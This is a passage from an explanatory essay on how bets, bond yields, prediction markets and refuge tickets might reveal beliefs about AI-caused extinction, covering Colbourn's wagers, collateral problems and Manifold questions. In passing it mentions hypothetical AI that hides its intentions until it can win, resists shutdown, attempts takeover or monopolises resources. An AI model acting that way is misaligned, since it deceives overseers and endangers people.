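To check whether the declines were due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. Declines as large as the real ones were rare within 15 trading days of the random dates. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, was about 0.04. For a window of 30 trading days it was 0.13, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard. A second test, which shifted the yields in time relative to the releases, gave weaker results, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.15 for the two windows.

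The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided by how forecasters reacted. Metaculus's median date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, with corrected p-values from the random-date test of 0.007 in the shorter window and 0.04 in the longer one.

In the simple theory, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that the average release would correspond to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, or some mixture of the two. Over 30 releases, the total would be 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability.

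These totals are hard to believe. If investors expected growth of 2 percent in late 2022, they would now expect only about half a percent, unless other news had raised their forecasts. A yearly probability that falls by 2.93 points must start at 2.93 percent or higher, and a risk of 2.93 percent a year adds up to about one chance in three over 13 years. It is also odd that faster progress in AI would make investors expect less growth.

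A change in the odds of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in those odds alone would move their prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio between the two prices shifted for maturities of nine years or more, though the shift was only marginally significant at the shortest of these maturities and clearer at longer ones.

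Several economists have since explained how good news about AI could lower yields. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model in which automation enriches shareholders but does much less for the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households raced to build up wealth before AI arrived, and one-year interest rates instead rose to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. Maresca reached both results from reasonable assumptions, which suggests that theory alone can't determine which way yields should move.

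Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a public-finance explanation. When the economy grows faster, the government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer and investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully priced this in, lower yields by about 0.7 points. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against an American default, which showed no strong pattern around the releases.

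In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A theory in which investors respond only to the speed of AI progress doesn't obviously predict that difference.

The question was still open in 2026. In an interview recorded in March for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, disagree about how AI will affect rates in the long run. Even a rise would be hard to interpret, because companies that borrow to build data centres can push rates up without any investor having changed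 her mind about extinction. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* describes how spending on data centres is already doing this, although weaker investment in housing has offset the effect for now.

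## Repayment, collateral and what the pessimist gains

An optimist who prepays a bet on doom is much less sure of getting his money back than someone who lends to the American government, because he hands over his stake years before he finds out whether the pessimist can or will repay him. He could ask for collateral, property he can take if she doesn't pay. But if she sets aside the full repayment in cash, she has less to spend than if she had never made the bet.

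Suppose she has savings of $20,000. He gives her $10,000 today, and she owes him $20,000 in four years if humanity survives.

| | Most she can spend before the deadline | If she spends it and humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| No bet | $20,000 | Has nothing and owes nothing |
| Bet without collateral | $30,000 | Has nothing and owes $20,000 |
| Bet with $20,000 locked away | $10,000 | Hands over the locked $20,000 and has nothing |

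With the cash locked away, she can spend $10,000 less than she could without the bet, whether or not the world ends, so even someone certain of doom should refuse. The result is the same if she keeps the $20,000 in her own account and resolves not to touch it, because money she still has when the world ends is no use to her.

The locked money could earn interest, but too little to make the bet worthwhile for her. To have $20,000 after four years at a real return of 5 percent, she would have to lock up about $16,500, which is $6,500 more than she receives. She comes out ahead only if her collateral earns more than 19 percent a year, and an optimist who could get that return would have no reason to bet.

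Comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) attribute the objection about locked money to Yudkowsky. One commenter turned it into advice: a pessimist who wants to fund a cause should give away $X of her own money rather than lock up $2X, which she expects never to get back, to obtain $X from somebody else. Zach Stein-Perlman thought people were looking at how much money the pessimist holds when they should look at how much she consumes. He allowed an exception for someone who plans to spend everything before the debt falls due, which is the kind of borrower an optimist should worry about.

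### Grilo's bet with Colbourn

Vasco Grilo took the optimist's side of Colbourn's €10,000 bet in 2024 without any collateral. He had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better use of the money. He saw betting with someone very worried about AI as a way to raise more money for animal welfare. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

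Grilo gave the €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs survive 2027, they owe €20,000 in January 2028, increased in line with American consumer prices from April 2024. Grilo will decide in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He prefers an organisation, because he would otherwise lose a tenth of it in tax. If he dies first, it goes to the last organisation he named, which at the time of the bet was The Humane League, a charity that campaigns for farm animals.

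Grilo also worked out how likely repayment had to be. He would otherwise have kept the money in a fund of global shares, where he assumed a real return of 5 percent a year. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, €1 would grow to about €1.20. The bet pays €2 for each €1 if Colbourn repays in full, so Grilo breaks even if the expected repayment is 60 percent (1.20/2) of what Colbourn owes him. That could be a 60 percent chance of full repayment or a certain repayment of €12,000.

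As with Caplan's choice between betting and investing, the probability of doom hardly matters here. The remaining 40 percent is a margin for default. Grilo actually expected to realise 90 percent of the potential benefit, which would give animal charities about $8,700 more than he had put in. (He converted this into 71,500 years of better life for chickens.)

Colbourn breaks even at a 50 percent probability of doom if he doesn't discount later money. He put his chance of never having to pay at about 50 percent. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after the deadline, so Colbourn expected to lose a little money.

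A commenter named Sasha worried about lending to sincere pessimists in general. Someone who thinks doom almost certain, and believes that money could help prevent it, has good reason to spend everything now and deal with the unpaid debt in the unlikely event that everyone survives. Colbourn answered that he put doom at perhaps 60 percent. He wrote that he would reject that attitude even at 90 percent, because people grabbing short-term gains at everyone else's expense had created the danger. Grilo expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as it did in 2024, so he didn't think Colbourn would become more desperate.

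That may be right about Colbourn, but the incentive doesn't disappear at the deadline. A pessimist who loses was wrong about the date but may still expect doom soon. In January 2028, Colbourn could easily think €20,000 would do a great deal of good at PauseAI, but he would have to send it to a charity for chickens instead.

### Collateral for a larger bet

Colbourn wanted to bet far more than €10,000. He had been offering similar terms on X for about a year, with stakes of up to $250,000, and had found one taker, for about $30. Grilo's post brought more offers, including one from a reader willing to bet up to six figures. Colbourn then had trouble finding a way to guarantee that he would pay.

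He proposed to pledge a house that he rents out. A house is better collateral than cash for a pessimist, because she can live in it or rent it out while a creditor has a claim on it. Suppose the woman with $20,000 in savings also owns a house worth $200,000 and pledges that instead. She can spend her savings and the optimist's $10,000, and she still has somewhere to live. If the world ends, she has had $10,000 more to spend than without the bet. The optimist is safe too, as long as a court would let him take the house, or at least make her sell it.

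Colbourn couldn't find a way to give a creditor that assurance. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract pledging the house would not be enforceable. Mortgage law restricts who may lend against a house and how, and a private bet on the apocalypse would be an unusual case for a court.

He also considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the bet ends, and smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically. Both would tie up his money, which was the original dilemma. Smart contracts are worse because cryptocurrency can lose half its value in a few months, so the borrower has to lock up much more than he owes.

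Promising future earnings is less of a sacrifice. A pessimist can't spend her 2031 salary today, so she loses nothing by promising part of it if the world ends first. Future earnings can be enough to back a small bet, and Caplan presumably doesn't worry about whether Yudkowsky will be able to find $200. For a debt of $250,000, an optimist would want to know much more about the pessimist's career, and AI might end that career without ending the world. Giving her an extra year after the deadline to earn the money wouldn't change much, since it amounts to making the same bet with a later date.

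Colbourn preferred to rely on his reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums he was betting, though he accepted that strangers might not take his word for it. Reputation is useful collateral because the debtor can keep using it unless he defaults. But it protects a creditor only while the debtor cares what the people who would hear of a default think of him. Colbourn was well known in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of the offers came from its members. He has since written that he no longer considers himself part of the movement because he objects to its support for the AI company Anthropic. Its members' opinion of him may therefore matter less to him than it did in 2024, though this doesn't suggest that he won't pay.

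Naming heirs, as Grilo's terms do, protects the optimist if the pessimist dies before the deadline. But if the pessimist has spent everything, her heirs inherit nothing to pay the debt with, and a court would be unlikely to make them pay it from their own savings.

### A gift deed with two instalments

In 2025 Colbourn made another agreement, with a forum user called bruce. They used a deed, a formal document that can make the promise of a gift legally binding, so they could describe the arrangement as two gifts instead of a wager. The terms are in a post by bruce (2025), *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, which links to a template by Tyrone-Jay Barugh that others can adapt. In the post, bruce warns that using the template does not guarantee an enforceable agreement.

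The user bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised to pay bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation. He owes each instalment only if more than a billion biological humans are alive when it is due.

The population test improves on the terms of Colbourn's other bets. If an AI killed all but a million people and Colbourn was among the survivors, he would still owe Caplan and Grilo money, but he would owe bruce nothing. One reader offered the same deal at half the size, even with a threshold of five billion, because he doubted a disaster that killed three billion people would stop there.

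Splitting the repayment reduces the creditor's risk. Once Colbourn has paid the first instalment, bruce has recovered more than 60 percent of the original gift, and if Colbourn missed it, bruce would know 18 months before the larger one falls due. But the pessimist has to start paying sooner. The total of $7,500 is a smaller multiple of the original gift than the doubling in Grilo's bet, but part of it comes due after only 16 months, so the real return is about 21 percent a year, almost the same as in Grilo's bet. A pessimist who doesn't otherwise discount later money would break even on either agreement if she put the risk of doom at about 17 percent a year.

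More than eight billion people were alive in July 2026, so the first instalment fell due. Neither party seems to have announced whether Colbourn paid it. That isn't evidence of a default, since people rarely announce paying a debt on time.

### Why Colbourn didn't simply borrow

Stein-Perlman called Grilo's bet a bad one for Colbourn. He thought Colbourn could borrow €10,000, give it to PauseAI and pay back about €15,000 four years later, even at a high interest rate. In his view, the market price for such a bet was the price of a four-year personal loan. Another commenter, Jason, suggested a loan against Colbourn's house, from a bank instead of the optimist.

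Colbourn replied, in an exchange that Grilo quoted under his post, that he had tried to get a mortgage on the property but failed because he had no stable income. He complained that banks don't care if an applicant has millions in assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent, and the lender could sell his collateral if its price fell too far.

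Even those loans look cheaper than the bet. At 10 percent a year, a debt of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 over the life of Grilo's bet, and at 15 percent it grows to about €16,700. Under the bet, Colbourn owes Grilo €20,000 before any adjustment for inflation. Avoiding the risk to his collateral might be worth some extra money, but probably not that much.

He also argued that €10,000 would do much more good at PauseAI in 2024 than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027. That is a good reason to donate early, but it doesn't explain why he should get the money from Grilo instead of using his own savings. Donating €10,000 of his own savings would have cost Colbourn that sum and whatever it would have earned by 2028, so the bet is cheaper only if the €10,000 would have more than doubled by then. He did expect his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double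 if humanity survived. Given those expectations, the bet makes financial sense, mainly as a way to stay invested.

His desire to campaign early also makes the bet harder to read as a forecast, because it raises his discount rate. A campaigner who thinks the next few years are decisive might value money now so much more than money later that he would accept Grilo's terms even if he thought doom before 2028 was quite unlikely.

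### Betting as a signal

Colbourn said his major motive was to signal how serious he was. He wanted people who dismissed the danger to put money on their view, and he thought a small bet would attract little attention because Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He would have preferred to bet against an effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, because he thought a bet with a hostile opponent would send a stronger signal than one with Grilo, who came from his own movement.

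One commenter objected that if people publicly take financially poor bets because the publicity helps their cause, observers can no longer treat a bet as evidence of what the bettor believes. The commenter cited a case they considered even worse, the investor Balaji Srinivasan's losing bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Colbourn denied that his bet was financially poor, citing the 50 percent chance he saw of never having to repay and the return he expected on his investments.

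The objection seems right, because the signal cost little. If humanity survives, the bet costs Colbourn €5,800 more than a loan at 10 percent would. A campaigner who privately thought AI was harmless would expect to pay the full €5,800 for the same publicity, while one who thought doom 50 percent likely would expect to pay half. The €2,900 difference isn't much of a barrier to an insincere campaigner.

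An ordinary donation can be better evidence of concern than a bet. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, Colbourn reports giving $180,000 to PauseAI and its American branch, which they don't have to repay. A gift of that size is hard to explain unless he is seriously worried. But it can't show when he expects doom or how likely he thinks it is, which a bet is supposed to show.

### Pessimists who don't borrow

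When Caplan announced his own bet with Colbourn in 2026, he added in a postscript that he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thought they obviously would if they took their view seriously. One reader wondered why pessimists weren't at least betting Caplan much more money.

Colbourn offered to borrow up to $250,000 on terms harsher than any bank would set for a reputable customer, but he lacked ways to convince lenders that he would repay them.

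Most pessimists' beliefs, though, don't imply that they should borrow massively. Suppose a woman will earn $100,000 over the next four years and, if humanity survives, another $100,000 over the four years after that. An extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much to spend, and she can borrow now if she repays double in the second four years. If she thinks doom within the first four years is 50 percent likely, she should borrow nothing. At 75 percent, she should borrow $20,000, which leaves her $60,000 for the second four years if humanity survives. Even at 90 percent, she should borrow only about $36,000.

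A bank loan at 7 percent above inflation would be more attractive to her. She should then borrow about $17,500 if she thinks doom is 50 percent likely, but still nothing if she thinks it is 10 percent likely. Caplan's criticism therefore applies to people with good credit who say that everyone will probably be dead in a few years, but not to someone who gives doom a 10 percent chance this century, even though she may be just as alarmed.

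Caplan also assumes that a pessimist wants to enjoy herself. A parent who expects disaster may want to spend the remaining time trying to prevent it, without creditors pursuing them. Someone replying on X asked whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't rearrange their finances around it. Some people do behave roughly as Caplan expects. A reader of Strange Loop Canon, the blog that published *Betting on AI Risk*, had met people who proudly said they weren't saving for retirement because of AGI. The reader doubted their motives, noting that people have always found excuses not to save.

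### Pessimists who don't trade

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommends that pessimists bet against the stock market by buying puts, which are options to sell shares at a fixed price and gain value when the market falls. Such a bet is expensive to hold, so people are unlikely to hold it without conviction. Cowen isn't impressed by people who list the shares they own, because shares tend to earn a normal return even for an investor who is completely wrong about AI.

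He had already answered the pessimists who say that the end will come too suddenly for anyone to profit. Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) points out that prices would fall as soon as enough investors began to worry. So someone who expects no fall before the end is predicting that neither events nor her own arguments will persuade enough investors to worry. Any profits would still be useful, since she could send them to Somalia and relieve some suffering in the years that remain.

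This argument should trouble a pessimist who expects a series of frightening public accidents. But it depends on fear outweighing greed in share prices. Suppose a put costs $2 and would pay $30 in a panic. It is worth buying only for someone who thinks a panic before it expires is more than about 7 percent likely. A pessimist who thinks doom is 50 percent likely should still not buy it if she thinks such a panic is only 5 percent likely, perhaps because she expects AI to make companies extremely profitable until shortly before the catastrophe.

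The policy newsletter Slow Boring makes a similar point in a reply to Cowen. It reports that investment advice from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic. Buying Nvidia had paid off well, and so would taking a job at Anthropic for the shares. People with this worry expect AI to become far more capable, which is a reason to buy. Some of them recommended options that pay only if the whole market rises very fast. Such options usually expire worthless, so Cowen can't dismiss them as easy bets, although they are bets on powerful AI rather than on doom.

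A Strange Loop Canon post first rejects Yudkowsky's claim that no trade is available, but ends up partly agreeing with him. Someone who expects a gradual catastrophe could keep buying long-dated puts or bet on larger price swings. With a few million dollars, she could ask a bank to design a security that pays out when AI causes a collapse. She might still run out of money before other investors came to agree with her. But someone who expects the end to come without warning has nothing to trade on. The post calls that belief unsatisfying because no evidence could refute it in advance. That is a fair complaint, but it is not a reason to doubt that people hold the belief.

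### Betting on protective policies

Simon Lermen objects that prepaid bets either lock up the pessimist's money or give the optimist no reason to expect repayment. He suggests that pessimists instead bet that governments will adopt policies that make survival more likely, such as an American moratorium on data centres before 2030 or an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins money she expects to live long enough to use, and if it isn't, she loses money she expected to have little time to spend.

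Suppose a market prices a moratorium at 10 percent, so that a $100 stake wins $900. A pessimist thinks she has a 90 percent chance of living to enjoy the money if the moratorium passes and a 50 percent chance if it doesn't. A dollar is then worth 1.8 times as much to her with a moratorium as without one, so her break-even probability for the moratorium falls from 10 percent to 100/(100 + 1.8 × 900), or about 6 percent. Her opponent only has to think that Congress is unlikely to act, whatever his view of doom.

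This design avoids the repayment problem, because both bettors can deposit their stakes at the start and the winner will normally be alive to collect. The pessimist has to lock up only $100, instead of twice what she hopes to receive.

Readers of the proposal found other problems. A pessimist who wants money to reduce the danger might need it most if a moratorium narrowly failed, since a strong moratorium would leave less for her to do. Good policy might also lead to a friendly AI that made everyone rich, and then her winnings would matter little. Her $100 also creates a small reward for stopping the moratorium from passing, for anyone able to do so.

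The bet also reveals less about doom than Caplan or Cowen would like. It can show that she thinks a moratorium would improve her chances of survival, but not whether she expects to survive without one. The price could also be a misleading forecast of policy, because a market full of pessimists like her would push it above the probability any of them believed.

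## Prediction markets on extinction

A prediction market lets many people trade shares that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. At a price of 30 cents, someone who thinks the event is 40 percent likely expects to gain by buying, and someone who thinks it is 20 percent likely expects to gain by selling. Trading tends to move the price somewhere between the traders' estimates, so people quote it as a probability. The price can't be read this way for extinction, because buyers who are right won't be alive to spend the payout.

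As before, let *w* be the relative value of a dollar if the event happens. Someone who buys a share at a price of *q* stakes *q* to win 1 − *q*, so if she gives the event a probability of *p*, she breaks even when

*p* × *w* × (1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) × *q*, which gives *q* = *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*).

If *w* is 1, someone who thinks a catastrophe is 20 percent likely will pay up to 20 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. If *w* is 0.1, meaning a dollar would be worth a tenth as much to her afterwards, perhaps because the shops would be empty, she will pay at most 2.4 cents. If the catastrophe is extinction, *w* is zero and she will pay nothing.

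An observer needs to know *w* to infer a probability from the price. A price of 13 cents implies a probability of 13 percent if *w* is 1, but 60 percent if *w* is 0.1. Nobody can look up *w*, and it differs between traders. For example, an Australian who expects her country to survive a nuclear war fairly well could have more use for winnings than a Londoner, unless the exchange pays in American dollars that the war has made worthless.

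The price of an extinction share can stay above zero, even though sellers win in every future where anyone is alive to collect, because selling ties up money. In practice, a seller buys a "no" share, which pays $1 if humanity survives, so when the extinction share costs 5 cents, she pays 95. If she can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, she should pay no more than about 85 cents in October 2026 for a dollar in January 2030. She therefore has nothing to gain from selling when the extinction price is below 15 cents. A buyer who only wants money has nothing to gain at any price, since a winning buyer would not be alive to collect. For a market that ends in 2100, the "no" share is worth less than 3 cents to the seller today, so almost any extinction price could persist.

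### Manifold's questions

The best-known extinction markets are on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money called mana. *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves to No if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. The human must be biological, so AIs and uploads don't count, but can be anywhere in the observable universe. The rules give no conditions for resolving to Yes. A user called jack, apparently the question's creator, said the omission was meant to be ironic. People who bet on Yes might conceivably collect if everyone had been uploaded and Manifold was still running.

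In the comments, jack also pointed out that this question was priced lower than one by the user Martin Randall on whether AI would wipe out humanity. Those prices can't both be sensible probabilities, since AI is only one of the ways humanity could die out.

*Probability of AI caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasts posted on LessWrong, gives prices from around early 2025. Randall's question, with a deadline of 2030, stood at 5 percent. A similar question by Yudkowsky, with an unusual rule for ending the market, stood at 13 percent. Questions with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all at 12 or 13 percent. By June 2026, according to Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, the 2100 question was at 14 percent with 814 traders and the 2060 question was at 12 percent with 209.

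The LessWrong comparison took the flat prices after 2060 to mean that traders see little danger after that date. If we also took Yudkowsky's 13 percent at face value, nearly all the risk up to 2150 would fall before 2030. I doubt many traders believe this, and the cost of waiting is a better explanation for the flat prices. Someone who thought 14 percent was far too high for 2100 could buy "no" shares at 86, but she would earn only about 0.2 percent a year.

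A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, a list of such questions, called them "mana-weighted polls". That seems fair, since people who buy Yes are stating an opinion, those with more mana get more votes, and a trader who is wrong has no particular reason to correct herself. On the most active question in the list, about how AI would kill everyone if it did, the leading answer was that AI would gradually monopolise resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic.

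### Betting with real money

It is unclear whether any real-money exchange offers a market on human extinction, and an American exchange would have legal reasons not to. In January 2026, *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that American regulators tolerate sports betting but are wary of markets that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars.

Kalshi, an exchange based in the United States, took $54 million in bets on when Ali Khamenei would lose power as Iran's supreme leader. Air strikes killed him in February 2026. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that Kalshi then said it didn't allow betting on death, cancelled the wagers and refunded them, which infuriated the traders who had been right. Someone who bet correctly on extinction would probably not survive to collect, and even if she did, the exchange might cancel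 her bet in the same way.

Kalshi's rival Polymarket, which long operated offshore, took more than $529 million in bets on a possible American attack on Iran. It also sells contracts on AI, though at least one of them concerns a disaster much milder than extinction, so the winner should be able to collect. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) gives that contract's price in October.

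### Cancelling the market early

Yudkowsky's question on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030 avoids the missing payout because it never pays out. Manifold is due to cancel it in 2027 and return everyone's mana. Until then, gains and losses count towards each trader's balance. A trader who buys a share at 13 and sells it at 20 has seven more mana to use in other markets, though the cancellation presumably takes the profit back. She makes that profit if other traders become more worried before 2027, so she is in effect betting on their opinions.

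This works only if some of the others bet what they believe. If everyone in the market cared only about mana, a share would be worth nothing on the last day, so there would be no sensible price to predict on any earlier day. If a core of traders is sincere, speculators can profit by predicting how news will change those traders' minds. The price may then react quickly to news, but its level still depends on who the sincere traders are.

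The LessWrong comparison suggested two reasons why Yudkowsky's question had a higher price than Randall's. Randall's rewards only people who bet on No, and people who agree with Yudkowsky are more likely to come across his question. The comparison also allowed that these people may know more about the subject. The prices don't show how much of the gap comes from each reason. Another question with the same early ending asked how likely extinction would be if someone developed a superintelligent AI by 2030, and its price was 32 percent.

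Cancelling later would give traders more evidence to react to, but they also need time to spend their winnings, so settling a few days before extinction would be hardly better than settling after it.

Fox had recommended the general idea as possibly the best available way to check beliefs about extreme futures. People would bet on how others will bet once the event is closer, on the assumption that the later bettors will know better. That assumption is reasonable for a danger that grows visibly. It is much less reasonable for an AI that hides its intentions until it can win, because the later traders would be as ignorant as the earlier ones. (Self-resolving markets, discussed in the next section, also pay people by a later forecast but choose that forecast more carefully.)

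### Lending traders their stakes

Manifold has at times given traders automatic, interest-free loans against their bets. These loans help pessimists bet on questions other than doom. A trader who expects the world to end before 2030 would normally avoid tying up mana in a question about the 2032 election. With a loan, she gets the mana back at once, and she never has to repay it if the world ends when she expects.

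Loans help less with extinction shares. Suppose Manifold lends a buyer the full 13 mana she paid for one. If humanity survives, she has to repay the 13. If humanity dies out, she owes nothing but can't collect her winnings, so at best she has had a free loan. A seller who buys a "no" share for 87 mana can also borrow his whole stake, so he ties up nothing and makes 13 if humanity survives. Lending on equal terms therefore helps sellers more and should push the price down, further from pessimists' estimates.

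The lender could reward the pessimist for being right only by giving her more than she staked, which would turn the share into a prepaid bet. A lender of real money would also want interest and collateral.

### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposed a market in tickets for places in a refuge. The refuge would be hidden in a mine with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would live there at any time, and it would open every six months to take in supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a set period. The organisers would auction the tickets years ahead, and people could then trade them. Hanson called the idea silly but thought it might be terribly useful.

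A refuge ticket improves its holder's chance of surviving a disaster, a benefit that doesn't depend on money keeping its value. The holder can also sell the ticket at a profit before a disaster if other people become more frightened.

Ticket prices would also change with interest rates and general wealth. To correct for this, Hanson paired each refuge with a resort that is just as spartan but gives little protection. The indicator of disaster would be the number of resort tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket. He worked out the comparison in more detail in *Compare Refuge, Resort*. The resort might be a cheap hotel near an airport, with the refuge dug underneath. He estimated that a shelter for 36 people, supplied for four years, would cost $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

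Suppose someone would pay $1,000 for a month in the resort and $5,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. She thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that month, and that being in the refuge would raise her chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points. The protection is worth $2,500 to her, so she should trade up to 3.5 resort tickets for a refuge ticket. If the refuge would raise her chance of surviving by only one percentage point, the protection is worth $50 and the ratio falls to 1.05, although the disaster is just as likely.

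That is a serious weakness for forecasting AI doom, because a mine might protect people from a nuclear war or a pandemic but probably not from an AI that is taking the planet apart for materials. The fewer people such an AI would leave alive, the less a ticket is worth. Fox also noted that ticket holders need time to reach the shelter, and that the people at the door must still honor tickets. One of Hanson's readers expected those in power to confiscate the tickets.

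Hanson proposed solutions to some of the practical problems. The refuge could sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, in case the first holder didn't arrive. It wouldn't have to honour every ticket, as long as there was a substantial chance that it would. Hanson cared more about comparing policies than about the overall level of risk. For example, before a government decided on a geoengineering programme, people could trade one set of tickets valid only if the programme went ahead and another valid only if it didn't. A lower ratio with the programme would mean traders expected it to make disaster less likely. Doubts about whether the refuge would honour its tickets would distort this comparison only if they depended on whether the programme went ahead.

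Such tickets might also fall outside gambling laws, since they are contracts for a real service. But ticket sales wouldn't cover the costs, so someone who cared about the forecasts or about saving humanity would have to fund the scheme.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong saw the same flaw in all these designs. In *Futarchy, Xrisks and Near Misses*, he objected that a rational bettor on extinction makes money only if the disaster happens. Someone who correctly estimates the risk at 10 percent will usually lose to someone who dismisses it, and if she wins, she has little time to spend the money. The objection is slightly too strong for refuge tickets, because she could resell hers during a scare, but then she is again profiting from other people's opinions.

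Armstrong suggested a market in near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident at a biotechnology laboratory. People who bet on these events still get paid only if something bad happens, but they survive to spend the money. Such events also happen often enough for both complacent and alarmist bettors to lose repeatedly.

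Manifold has many questions of this kind about AI. One is whether a botched AI takeover or an AI's attempt to avoid shutdown will kill more than 100 people before 2050. It was at 27 percent in June 2026, with 54 traders, according to Accrue.

Prices can depend heavily on how a question defines disaster. In *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a question about a million deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI before 2030 stood at 32 percent. In February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* stood at 3 percent for the period to 2030. The first question counts economic damage and people's misuse of AI, while the second requires that the AI acted in a way its operators couldn't reasonably predict. Only eight people had traded on the second, and they put the chance by 2100 at 78 percent. Other prices contradicted each other.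 A question on whether AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 stood at 56 percent, while its companion for at least 1,000 deaths stood at 55 percent.

Judging the outcome would be difficult too. Under Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, a user asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory started it with a bioweapon designed with the help of AI. The creator hadn't decided, and said it would depend partly on how clearly human blunders were to blame. With real money at stake, such decisions could become dangerous. The Nation reports that after Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel covered an Iranian missile strike in March 2026, Polymarket bettors pressed him to change his report so that the strike wouldn't count, and one who had staked $900,000 threatened his life.

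Even with a perfect market in small disasters, forecasters would still have to work out what those disasters imply about extinction. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, noted that the sizes of many kinds of disaster seem to follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance by about the same number. For some kinds, including wars, most of the expected harm comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth.

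Suppose the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people is 30 percent. Extinction would kill about eight billion, which is nearly four tenfold increases in the death toll. If each tenfold increase halves the chance, the probability of extinction is about 2 percent, but if each divides it by ten, the probability is about 0.004 percent. We would need a long record from a market in small disasters to learn which estimate is closer to the truth.

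Deaths from AI disasters may not follow a power law. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires the deaths to occur in under three months, was at 5 percent in March 2025, with seven traders. Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone, so the market effectively covered only the narrower and less likely case where Manifold survived to pay out. If he is right, a low price for medium-sized disasters, or several years without one, would not show that extinction is unlikely.

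### Asking a panel of survivors

Traders can bet on what survivors will later say the risk of extinction was, instead of on whether humanity will survive. For Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe...*, the creator plans to poll philosophers, forecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences in 2100. Respondents will give the probability that people in 2023 should have assigned to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. If the creator has died, whoever takes over is supposed to run the poll the same way.

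This removes the worst payment problem, because a trader who thought the risk was high can still win if the world survives. The price was 38 percent in September 2025, far above those of the ordinary extinction questions. The difference can't be confidently attributed to the better incentives, because only 17 people had traded and the question also counts fates worse than extinction. Traders also have to wait until 2100. According to a comment on Fox's post, someone called Luke had suggested a similar poll for 2040, but on which kind of AGI would come first. It would survey 20 named younger people whose judgement the bettors respected.

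A reader of the Manifold question predicted enormous hindsight bias, because people who have lived safely to 2100 may find it hard to believe that they were ever in much danger. Another user replied that people had estimated the risks of the Cuban missile crisis without being badly biased this way.

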